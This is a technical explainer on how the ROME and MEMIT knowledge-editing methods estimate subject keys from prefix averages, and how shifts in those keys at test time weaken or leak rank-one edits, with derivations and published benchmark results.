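# Subject Keys in Rank-One Fact Editing: How They Are Estimated and Why They Shift in Use

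## How a rank-one edit stores a fact under a subject key

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's output about a particular fact without retraining the model. One family of methods, called locate-then-edit, picks the layers that seem to hold the fact and rewrites some of their weights with a closed-form update, which is computed from a formula rather than by training the weights further. The family began with two papers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which inserts one fact by changing one matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once across several layers.

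Newer editors still build on ROME and MEMIT. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an optimal edit by MEMIT's objective, and *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) runs ROME and MEMIT alongside two of their successors as the standard published editors.

ROME and MEMIT associate the new fact with an internal vector, the subject key, which represents the fact's subject. Both methods must estimate this key when they make the edit, and the vector the model computes from a later prompt may not match the estimate.

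### Facts, tokens and the end of the subject's name

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In Meng and colleagues' example for ROME, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is the city it stands in, and the object is Seattle. The edit replaces Seattle with a new object o*, Paris. Triples have a direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits.

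A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones so far. It holds one vector per token, the hidden state, and sends it up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in most of the first ROME experiments. A layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. If h is the state on entering a layer, the layer computes

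h_out = h + a + m, where m = W σ(W_in γ(h + a)).

Here a is the contribution of attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens, and m is the contribution of the MLP, a two-matrix network that processes each token separately. The first matrix, W_in, expands the state (after a normalisation γ) into a wider vector, and a nonlinearity σ acts on each entry. The second matrix, W, which ROME edits, maps the result back to the width of the stream.

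Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The state at the last token of "Space Needle" therefore depends on the name and on any text before it, which attention in the lower layers has already mixed in, but not on text after the name. The word "city" can affect this state in "Which city is the Space Needle in?" but not in "The Space Needle is located in the city of", where all the words about location come after the name.

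Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model lost the answer, then restored single internal states to their clean values and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring runs of MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring runs of attention outputs recovered only 1.6. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) also supports this choice of position. It shows that when the state there is decoded into vocabulary, the share of words related to the subject grows through the layers until they make up close to half of the top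 50 tokens.

Some facts depart from the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". The pattern also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in small Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced a larger Qwen model and found the usual MLP site, with early attention in a secondary role. They also point out that the layer where tracing finds a fact need not be the best layer to edit, and they choose their edit layers by measuring edits directly. The edit needs a matrix whose input identifies the subject and whose output can sway the prediction, but it does not depend on having found where the fact is stored.

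### The output matrix as an associative memory

ROME treats W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. Any matrix can act as a store of pairs: put in a key vector k, get out a value vector v = Wk. With the keys as columns of a matrix K and the values as columns of V, the store works if

WK ≈ V.

The best available W is a least-squares fit that returns every value with some error, because real keys overlap and a layer receives far more of them than it has dimensions. If the keys were perpendicular and of length one, W could be the sum of the products v_i k_iᵀ, and each key would return exactly its own value.

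In the MLP, the key is the activation after the nonlinearity, which is the vector that enters W:

k = σ(W_in γ(h + a)).

The value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600. On this view, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" encodes which thing the text is about, and the value encodes what the model has memorised about it, including that it is in Seattle.

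Attention also has keys and values, but they play no part here. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which popularised the view of MLPs as memories, uses "key" for a single neuron's fixed set of weights, which matches some pattern in the text. ROME's key is instead the whole vector of activations, which changes with the input.

### The ROME update

To move the Space Needle, the editor needs three things. The first is k*, the subject key, which ROME takes as an average over several short texts that end in "Space Needle". The second is v*, an MLP output that makes the model say Paris. The third is C = KKᵀ, the covariance matrix of the stored keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. (The keys are not centred on their mean, so "second-moment matrix" would be the stricter name.) ROME then looks for the new matrix that disturbs the stored keys least while mapping k* exactly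 to v*:

minimise ‖W_new K − WK‖² subject to W_new k* = v*.

The solution is

W_new = W + (v* − W k*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

Let D = W_new − W be the change in the weights. The total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys is the trace of D C Dᵀ, and the constraint requires D k* = v* − W k*. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives D C = Λ k*ᵀ for some column vector Λ, so D = Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Substituting this into the constraint gives Λ = (v* − W k*) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*). The original ROME derivation minimises ‖W_new K − V‖² instead and relies on the assumption that pre-training left W at the least-squares optimum. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) uses the formulation above, which gives the same formula without that assumption.

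The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column vector times a row vector. The row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*), detects the subject. Multiplying it by an incoming key gives a number that is exactly 1 for k* and ideally close to 0 for the key of anything else. The column, v* − W k*, is the difference between what the MLP should now add for the Space Needle and what it already adds. The edited layer's output is its old output plus the column multiplied by that number.

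C determines what the detector is sensitive to. Suppose keys had only two entries and ordinary text used the first one heavily, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and suppose k* = (1, 1). The detector is then roughly (0.01, 0.99). It relies almost entirely on the second entry, which other text rarely uses, so a common key such as (1, 0) picks up only about 1% of the edit. Without C, the detector would be (0.5, 0.5), and the same key would pick up half of the edit. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the edit in ROME, because the constant cancels.

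Meng and colleagues find v* by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector, run the rest of the model, and adjust the vector until "The Space Needle is located in the city of" continues with Paris. They repeat the prompt after several random prefixes so that the vector works in more than one context. A second term in the loss penalises any shift in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the vector doesn't produce Paris by making the Space Needle into something else. On GPT-2 XL, the optimisation takes at most 20 steps and the whole edit about two seconds. The key identifies the Space Needle, and the relation enters the edit only through v*, which encodes "stands in Paris".

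### MEMIT: many facts, several layers, no exact constraint

MEMIT drops the demand that W_new k* equal v* exactly. For a batch of new keys K₁ with target outputs V₁, it minimises the sum of two squared errors, one on the stored keys and one on the new pairs:

‖W_new K − WK‖² + ‖W_new K₁ − V₁‖².

The solution is W_new = W + R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − W K₁ is the difference between the target values and the current outputs. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over Wikipedia text times a weight λ, typically 15,000. The scale does matter here, because a larger λ protects old knowledge better but writes new facts more weakly. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, so a subject such as the Space Needle has six keys, one per layer. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should have at the end of "Space Needle" for the model to answer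 Paris. It then writes a sixth of the required change at layer 3, a fifth of what is still missing at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 takes the remainder. Each edit alters the input to the layers above, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after each one.

ROME and MEMIT make nearly the same update when editing a single fact in a single layer. ROME divides by k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*, whereas MEMIT in effect divides by 1 + k*ᵀ C₀⁻¹ k*, so MEMIT's output falls somewhat short of the target even when the key is perfect. Gupta and colleagues compared them in this setting on 1,000 facts and found almost identical scores on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, success on paraphrases was 96.7% for ROME and 91.7% for MEMIT, so MEMIT's softer constraint can reduce paraphrase success.

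Liu and colleagues weight the error on the new facts and the error on the stored keys separately, and recover other editors as limiting cases. An infinite weight on the new facts gives ROME and EMMET, Gupta and colleagues' batched version of ROME, while an infinite weight on the stored keys gives AlphaEdit (2025), which allows only edits that leave those keys' outputs unchanged. In all of these editors, the key for looking up the fact is still the activation at the subject's last token.

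### How researchers score an edit

Three properties matter, and later work sometimes calls them reliability, generalisation and locality.

- Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit: "The Space Needle is located in the city of" now leads to Paris.
- Generalization is success on paraphrases of it, such as "The Space Needle can be found in".
- Specificity is the absence of change elsewhere. Other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle.

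Most of the experiments use CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability. A typical record has two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original object. These subjects are chosen to be close to the edited one because an edit is most likely to unintentionally change the model's answers about similar subjects.

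The usual scores compare two probabilities. An edit counts as effective if Paris has become more probable than Seattle, and a neighbour counts as intact if Seattle remains more probable than Paris. This test is lenient because Paris can be more probable than Seattle even when the model would write something else. The objects are also short. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of 20,877 CounterFact targets are a single token for Llama 3.

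| Model and editor | Edits in the model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

These percentages come from the two 2022 papers. Specificity should be compared with that of the unedited model, which already gets about a fifth of the neighbours wrong. ROME collapses at 10,000 edits because single edits are applied one after another. On GPT-J, it does well up to 10 edits but is degrading by 32. With few edits, ROME generalizes better than MEMIT, and Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint.

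CounterFact's paraphrases reword the question, and some also open with an unrelated sentence. In one record about the American football player Percy Snow, a paraphrase begins with the name and dates of Victoriano Salado Alvarez before asking which position Snow plays. When the model reaches the end of "Percy Snow", attention can draw on this unrelated text, so the key that enters W differs from the one the bare prompt would give.

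## How ROME and MEMIT estimate the subject key

To address this problem, Meng and colleagues designed ROME to average the key over a prefix set, a group of short texts placed before the subject. If they read k* from a single prompt, the edit would fit whatever text came before "Space Needle" in that prompt, and it might have only a weak effect when the name appeared elsewhere. Averaging keeps what the keys have in common, which should mainly be the identity of the subject, and reduces the influence of each text.

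### ROME's procedure, step by step

To estimate the key for the Space Needle in GPT-2 XL, ROME goes through five steps:

1. The unedited model generates N short texts, x₁ to x_N.
2. ROME places each text before the subject.
3. The model processes each combined text up to the edited layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.
4. ROME reads the vector that enters W at the last token of "Space Needle".
5. ROME averages the N vectors.

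With s for the subject and k(·) for the activation at its last token, the result is

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s).

The edit's detector, the row vector whose product with k* is exactly 1, is linear, so its responses to the N separate keys also average exactly 1. Individual responses can be higher or lower, so even within the prefix set, some contexts get slightly more than the intended change and others slightly less.

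Meng and colleagues describe the prefix set as 50 sequences of 2 to 10 tokens in the main text, but as 20 texts in the appendix, ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10. They almost certainly used the appendix version for their results, because the combined score they give for it, 89.2, is the harmonic mean of ROME's efficacy, generalization and specificity on GPT-2 XL in the table above.

The model generates the prefixes described as random, so they are not strings of arbitrary tokens. In later copies of the ROME code, each token is picked from the model's five most probable next tokens. A prefix therefore reads like the start of an ordinary English sentence, cut off at a set length. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) gives "Therefore, I like." and "He is a." as examples. The code adds the full stop, and the prompt follows as a new sentence.

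The equation above puts only the subject after the prefix. The code puts the whole editing prompt there, as does the formula given by Gupta and colleagues. In Meng and Bau's *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* (2022), the official code repository, an edit request consists of a prompt with a slot (such as "{} plays the sport of"), a subject ("LeBron James") and a new object ("football"). For this request, the two versions give the same key because "plays the sport of" comes after the name.

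They differ when the prompt has words before the slot. If the request is "The city that is home to {} is", every text in the average has "The city that is home to" immediately before "Space Needle", so averaging can't reduce the influence of these words. The estimated key then depends on the wording of the request, and a paraphrase that opens with "The Space Needle" will produce a somewhat different key.

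The code also adds the prompt without a prefix as one more context. When there are 20 prefixes, this context has a weight of 1/21, or about 5%. It is the only one in which the subject can come first in the model's input, and that position has problems of its own.

The code generates the prefixes once and reuses them for every edit in a run. An experiment on thousands of facts therefore averages over many subjects but uses only one draw of prefixes, so confidence intervals computed across facts don't include the variation between draws.

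### How much the averaging helps

Meng and colleagues compared the default set of twenty short prefix texts with three alternatives on GPT-2 XL. The combined score was 89.2 with the default set and 86.1 with no prefix. It was 89.3 when they added ten 50-token texts to the default set, and 89.2 when they used sixty short texts instead of twenty.

We can't tell from the combined score which of its three parts fell when the prefixes were removed. If efficacy stayed at 100 and specificity at 75.4, a score of 86.1 implies that generalization dropped from 96.4 to about 86. That would make sense, since the prefixes are meant to help the edit carry over to other contexts. But the experiment doesn't isolate the key. ROME also uses the prefixes when it optimises v*, so removing them may have made the value vector worse too. The released code also combines the prefixed and unprefixed keys in a single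 update, a bug that matters most when the subject is the first token.

Gupta and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison using two corrected versions of the code: r-ROME, which uses the prefixed key throughout the update, and p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key throughout. They made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits with each version on two models.

| Model | Key | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
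| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | Prefixed (r-ROME) | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | Unprefixed (p-ROME) | 99.7 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 87.2 |
| GPT-J | Prefixed (r-ROME) | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-J | Unprefixed (p-ROME) | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |

On GPT-2 XL, averaging raises generalization by 7 points and lowers efficacy by less than one point. A small drop in efficacy is expected because the efficacy test uses the editing prompt, for which the unprefixed key is exact and the averaged key is only approximate. On GPT-J, generalization rises by just 2 points, but the unprefixed key already succeeds on 97% of paraphrases, which leaves little room for improvement. The new object's margin over the old one on paraphrases rises more clearly, from 63.0 to 70.9 percentage points on GPT-J and from 46.6 to 59.7 on GPT-2 XL.

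So averaging over some prefixes is better than using none. The rest of Meng and colleagues' ablation doesn't show that longer prefixes are unnecessary, because the test could hardly have detected a benefit from them. CounterFact's prompts are short templates filled with a name, preceded by at most an unrelated sentence, which is close to what the default prefix set already contains. An edit's score on this test would not drop if the edit failed in the middle of a long article.

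The score also had almost no room to improve. With efficacy at 100 and specificity at 75.4, perfect generalization would have raised it only to 90.2, one point above the default. The 50-token texts made up a third of the enlarged set, so they could move the average key at most about a third of the way towards the key that long prefixes alone would give. We therefore can't learn much about long contexts from the difference between 89.2 and 89.3.

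### What MEMIT does differently

MEMIT uses the same kind of average at each edited layer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes MEMIT's prefixes as sequences that the model generates from the fixed opening words "The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You". As in the ROME code, the whole prompt follows the prefix, and MEMIT reads the activation at the subject's last token.

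Meng and colleagues give every text equal weight in their formula for the MEMIT key. The released code does something else. It generates one prefix of about ten tokens from each opening word, averages the five resulting keys, and then averages that result with the key from the bare prompt p:

k* = ½ k(p) + ½ · (1/5) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + p).

The bare prompt thus has a weight of 50% in MEMIT, and each prefixed text has a weight of 10%. In ROME, the bare prompt has a weight of about 5%. MEMIT's key lies midway between the unprefixed key and the average prefixed key, so it may not be close to either if the two are far apart.

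Because MEMIT edits several layers, its own edits can also cause key drift, a problem ROME doesn't have. If MEMIT collected all six of GPT-J's keys from the original model, changing layer 3 would make the other five out of date.

MEMIT therefore reads each layer's keys from the partly edited model, which protects the facts within one batch. If an editor later applies a second batch, the new changes to layer 3 shift the first batch's upper-layer keys, and MEMIT does not update them. ROME avoids this problem as long as it keeps editing the same layer. The key at layer 18 depends on the layers below and on that layer's own attention and W_in, and ROME changes none of these, so the key for a given prompt is the same after 10,000 edits as it was before the first. ROME's collapse over many edits must therefore have another cause.

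### Sampling error and the distribution gap

For two reasons, a key averaged over a few prefixes can differ from the key the model computes on a real prompt. The editor may have drawn too few prefixes to give a good estimate of the average over all the prefixes the model could have generated. That average may also be the wrong target, because real prompts don't resemble the prefixes.

To separate the two, let μ be the subject's average key over every prefix that the generating procedure could produce, and let S be the average squared distance of individual keys from μ. Let μ′ and S′ be the same quantities for the prompts that users actually write. If the editor draws N prefixes independently, the expected squared key drift is

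E‖k′ − k*‖² = ‖μ′ − μ‖² + S′ + S/N.

The first term is the distribution gap, which does not depend on N. The middle term is the ordinary variation among real prompts, which no single k* can remove because one vector can't equal many different ones. The last term is the sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. Measuring distance after rescaling by the covariance matrix would change the sizes of the terms but not this structure.

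In the most favourable case, real prompts look exactly like the prefixes, so the gap is zero, S′ equals S, and the expected squared drift is S(1 + 1/N). This is 2S with one prefix, 1.2S with five, 1.05S with twenty and about 1.02S with sixty. Going from twenty to sixty prefixes therefore reduces the drift by only about 3%, which fits the unchanged score in Meng and colleagues' ablation. If there is a gap, the extra prefixes reduce the drift by an even smaller fraction. For example, when ‖μ′ − μ‖² is 2S, the total falls only from 3.05S to 3.02S.

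The same reasoning applies to MEMIT, although it uses only five prefixes. MEMIT averages the key from the bare prompt, which has no sampling error, with the mean key over the five prefixes, which has a squared sampling error of S/5. Because the prefixed mean gets a weight of one half, its squared error is divided by four, so the complete key has a squared error of S/20, the same as an average over twenty prefixes. MEMIT's estimate differs from ROME's mainly in its target, which is the midpoint between the prefixed and the unprefixed key.

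The fixed opening words contribute to the gap. Generating a thousand continuations of "Therefore" averages out the differences between them, but they all still begin with "Therefore". The full stop before the prompt is also in every text. If the template opens with the subject, the name always comes at or near the beginning of a sentence, and more sampling will never place it in the middle of one.

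### Contexts missing from the prefix set

The default prefixes are about ten tokens of generic English prose at most, and the model writes them without reference to the fact being edited. Many common settings fall outside this range:

- Role tokens. A chat model normally reads special markers, and often a system message, before it reaches the user's question.
- Long documents. The Space Needle may come up thousands of tokens into an article, where attention has far more text to draw on than one broken-off sentence.
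- Questions and instructions. In "Which city is the Space Needle in?", the words that express the relation come before the name and in the same sentence.
- Code. A program may contain the name as a string, with brackets and variable names around it.
- Other languages. A German sentence can contain the English name unchanged, so that the subject's tokens are the same but everything before them is different.
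- Text about the subject. A travel guide may have discussed Seattle and its skyline for several paragraphs, or mentioned the Space Needle already.

The formula doesn't give the size of the gap for any of these. A long context might hardly change the key if attention at the edited layer still draws mostly on the words of the name, while a short question might change it a lot.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the default prefixes cover too little text related to the fact. Park and colleagues compared the value vectors they obtained with MEMIT-style prefixes and with prefixes that contained the subject, the old object or the new object. The related prefixes produced much more varied vectors. They argue that the generic prefixes have little influence on the fact being edited, which is why their own editor uses related ones. Although they compared values rather than keys, the value in an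 unedited layer is W times the key, so two contexts that produce different MLP outputs at the subject must also have different keys there.

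## How much of an edit survives when the key shifts

How much a shifted key weakens an edit depends on the direction of the shift, and some shifts do not weaken it. The ROME formula gives the exact loss.

### The recalled fraction

Suppose a user asks the edited model about the Space Needle, and let k′ be the test-time key, the vector that enters W_new at the last token of the name. Multiplying out the ROME update gives

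W_new k′ = W k′ + f (v* − W k*), where f = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k′) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

The recalled fraction f is the response of the edit's detector to k′, and it multiplies the edit vector, v* − W k*. At f = 0.5, the layer's output changes by half the intended amount, and at f = 0 it doesn't change. A negative f pushes the output away from Paris. f can also exceed 1, which makes the change larger than intended.

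This is exact for the edited layer, provided that the update uses the same k* throughout, as the published formula does. The prompt changes only how much of the edit vector is added. Because f doesn't depend on v*, if a context gives f = 0.3 for the Space Needle, edits to its city, architect and height that share the same k* will each lose 70% of their effect in that context.

To see which kinds of drift matter, write k′ = k* + d. Then

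f = 1 + (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ d) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*),

so only the part of d that lies along C⁻¹k* has any effect on f. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, which leaves 6,399 independent directions in which it can drift at no cost to the edit. The expected squared drift calculated earlier is therefore only a rough guide to how much of an edit survives.

### A similar key can miss the edit

Take keys with two entries, and let C be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so that the first entry is typically about 10 in size and the second about 1. Let k* = (10, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.1, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 2. For a test-time key (x, y), the recalled fraction is

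f = (0.1x + y) / 2.

At k′ = (10, 0), this gives f = 1/2. The cosine of the angle between the two keys, or cosine similarity, is 100 / (√101 × 10) = 0.995, so the keys are almost identical by the usual measure. At k′ = (10, −1), the angle is still less than 12 degrees and the cosine is 99/101 = 0.98, but f = (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so none of the edit survives.

If we replace C with the identity matrix, the formula becomes f = (10x + y)/101, and the fraction of the edit that survives for the same two keys is 0.99 and 0.98.

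| Test-time key | Cosine with k* | f with C = diag(100, 1) | f with the identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (10, 0) | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| (20, 0) | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| (0, 2) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show errors in the other direction. The key (20, 0) points the same way as (10, 0) but is twice as long, and it recalls the whole edit. The key (0, 2) also recalls the whole edit, even though it is almost perpendicular to k*, so we cannot predict from cosine similarity alone whether an edit will take effect.

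With the identity matrix, more of the edit survives the shift here, but the edit also affects unrelated text more. Since C has no off-diagonal entries, the two entries of ordinary keys are uncorrelated, so a key like (10, −1) may well belong to another subject. Averaged over ordinary text, f² is 0.98 with the identity and 0.5 with C.

Even 0.5 would be a disastrous amount of leakage, but it is that high because the keys here have only two dimensions. When C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, the average of f² over the same text is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and the average of kᵀC⁻¹k is exactly the number of entries in a key. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so for a typical edited key, f on other text would be about 1/√6400, or 1/80.

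### Whitened similarity

The example is easier to picture after dividing each entry by its typical size, 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Then k* becomes (1, 1), (10, 0) becomes (1, 0), and (10, −1) becomes (1, −1). The last two now make angles of 45 and 90 degrees with k*. For a general C, multiplying keys by C^(−1/2), called whitening, has the same effect. The whitened similarity of k′ and k* is the dot product of the whitened keys, k′ᵀC⁻¹k*, and f is this number divided by the whitened similarity of k* with itself.

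Without the division, the similarity is hard to interpret. For example, *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a whitened similarity of 3,898.8 between "Michael Jordan" and a passage ending in "Kobe". This could mean a large or a small leak, depending on the similarity of Jordan's key with itself.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, arrived at the same coefficient from a different problem. They wanted to explain why models break down after many successive ROME-style edits. After n edits, the output for some other stored key k_j has changed by

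p(k₁, k_j) e₁ + p(k₂, k_j) e₂ + … + p(k_n, k_j) e_n,

where e_i is the edit vector of the i-th edit and p(k_i, k_j) is the recalled fraction of that edit at k_j. An editor wants this fraction to be 1 wherever the edited subject appears and 0 everywhere else. Key drift pulls it away from 1, and interference between facts pulls it away from 0.

Measurements by Hu and colleagues also suggest that the angles between raw keys are uninformative in real models. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, they found that the angles between the whitened keys of 128 CounterFact subjects cluster around 90 degrees. They found no such tendency for the raw keys.

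In the first layer of GPT-J, Hu and colleagues report a fraction of 1.00 between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", and also between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP reads only the embedding of the current token. Each pair ends in the same characters, and so probably in the same token, which makes the two keys identical. This is a simpler explanation for the high values than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is that the subjects are related in meaning. MEMIT's edits to GPT-J start at layer 3, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name. However, Hu and colleagues also found that interference generally increases towards the later layers.

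### What an average of 1 can hide

Over ROME's prefix set, f averages exactly 1, but individual values can differ widely. Suppose the set has two prefixes, which give the keys (10, 2) and (10, 0). Their mean is (10, 1), the k* of the example, and both keys have a cosine of 0.995 with it. Yet one produces 1.5 times the edit and the other produces half of it.

For prompts from another source, let μ′ be the mean key. Since f is linear in k′, its mean over these prompts is

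(k*ᵀ C⁻¹ μ′) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

The average fraction of the edit recovered across a set of prompts equals the fraction recovered with their mean key, because variation between individual prompts cancels out. So if less of the edit is recovered on average with chat questions than with Wikipedia sentences, the mean key for chat questions must have shifted along C⁻¹k*.

Users see answers to individual prompts, so the mean of f doesn't determine how often an edit works for them. An edit that needs f ≥ 0.4 succeeds every time if all the prompts have f = 0.5. If half the prompts have f = 1 and half have f = 0, the mean is still 0.5, but the edit fails half the time.

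The weights in the average also matter. In ROME, the bare prompt has so little weight that even if the edit had no effect on it (f = 0), the twenty prefixed contexts would need an average f of only 1.05 to compensate. In MEMIT, where the bare prompt has half of the weight, they would need an average f of 2.

### MEMIT never recalls the whole edit

For one fact in one layer, the MEMIT update is (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ (C₀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard formula for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change, turns its recalled fraction into

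f = (k*ᵀ C₀⁻¹ k′) / (1 + k*ᵀ C₀⁻¹ k*).

If C₀ is the matrix of the worked example, the 1 in the denominator limits f to 2/3 even when k′ = k*. The value of f is then 1/3 for the key (10, 0) and still 0 for (10, −1). MEMIT lowers every fraction by the same factor, so the relative loss from key drift is the same as in ROME.

C₀ equals λC, where C is the average of kkᵀ, so the fraction of the edit recalled at k* is q/(λ + q), with q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In Llama-3.1-8B a key has 14,336 entries, so q averages 14,336 over ordinary text. With the typical λ of 15,000, a subject key with this average q would recall only 49% of the edit in a single layer.

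Editing several layers makes up for much of this shortfall, because Meng and colleagues recompute the remaining change before they edit each layer. If every layer delivers 49% of its intended share, and the layers in between pass the change on unaltered, five layers deliver about three quarters of the total. Under key drift, each layer has its own f, so a poor match in one layer removes only part of the edit, but it also alters the hidden state from which the next layer computes its key.

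When facts are edited in a batch, the output at k′ changes by a weighted sum of all the batch's edit vectors, only one of which belongs to the subject in the prompt. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures these weights for batches of 50 edits made in English and tested in other languages. It compares the overall size of the 2,450 weights that link different facts with that of the 50 weights that link each fact to its own translation.

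The ratio was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu. Because there are 49 times as many weights between different facts, a ratio of 7 would mean that a typical wrong fact contributes as strongly as the right one. German is somewhat below that level, and Hindi and Urdu are above it.

### Why a partial edit can still succeed

For the edit to succeed, the new answer only has to outscore the old one. Suppose that before the edit, Seattle's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 4 points higher than Paris's, and that the full edit shifts the difference by 11 points in favour of Paris. If the shift is proportional to f, Paris outscores Seattle whenever f is above 4/11, or about 0.36. At f = 0.5, Paris leads by 1.5 points, which makes it about 4.5 times as probable as Seattle.

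Editing methods create this slack by optimising v* until the new answer is almost certain. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that after a ROME edit, the new object's probability on the editing prompt exceeded the original's by an average of 97.9 percentage points. On paraphrases the gap fell to 62.7 points, but the new object was still more probable than the original 96.4% of the time.

We would see this pattern if f were often below 1 on paraphrases but rarely below the threshold. But key drift may not be the whole explanation, because a paraphrase also changes the words after the subject, and these can affect how strongly the last token of the prompt draws on the subject's state.

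Fewer edits carry over to paraphrases under a stricter test. Yan and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the model ranks the new object first. On Llama-2-7B, ROME met that standard on all of the editing prompts but on only 63.8% of paraphrases. Gupta and colleagues required the new object only to rank above the old one, and reported 96.7% on paraphrases for the same editor and model. The two experiments used different samples of facts, and possibly different paraphrases, so the test may not account for the whole difference.

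Edits also tolerate some error in the value. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) found that after single-fact edits, v* tolerated random noise of length up to about 93 before the new answer became unreliable. Random noise is a mild test because most of it lies in directions that don't affect the answer, whereas a low f removes part of the edit vector.

### Two bounds on whitened similarity

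Yan and colleagues turn this kind of threshold into formal requirements. They consider the simplest route from the edited layer to the answer, in which one attention layer reads the subject's state, multiplies it by a matrix W_V, and passes the result to the output. The model scores each word by the product of that result and the word's output vector. Let w_P and w_S be the output vectors for Paris and Seattle, and let β be the whitened similarity between a test-time key and k*.

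For a prompt that asks about the edited fact, the edit has to overcome Seattle's original lead, ε₁, and give Paris a new lead, ε₂. This requires

β ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_P − w_S)ᵀ W_V‖ ‖v*‖).

With only two possible answers, a lead of about 2.2 logits gives the leading one a probability of 90%. The bound has to hold for every equivalent prompt, so the prompt with the worst match determines how large v* must be.

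For an unrelated prompt, the correct answer leads Paris by some margin ε₃, and the edit must not use it up. The corresponding bound is

|β| ≤ ε₃ / (max ‖w − w_P‖ ‖W_V‖ ‖v*‖),

where the maximum is over the output vectors w of all words.

Yan and colleagues present both bounds as conditions that a successful edit must satisfy, but their proofs show this only for the bound on equivalent prompts. Both proofs replace the actual effect of the edit with the largest effect that vectors of that size could have. For equivalent prompts, the edit must fail below the bound, and it may still fail above it if v* points in an unhelpful direction. For unrelated prompts, staying within the bound is sufficient to preserve a neighbouring fact but not necessary. A fact can exceed the bound and survive, because the edit may push mostly in directions that don't affect its answer.

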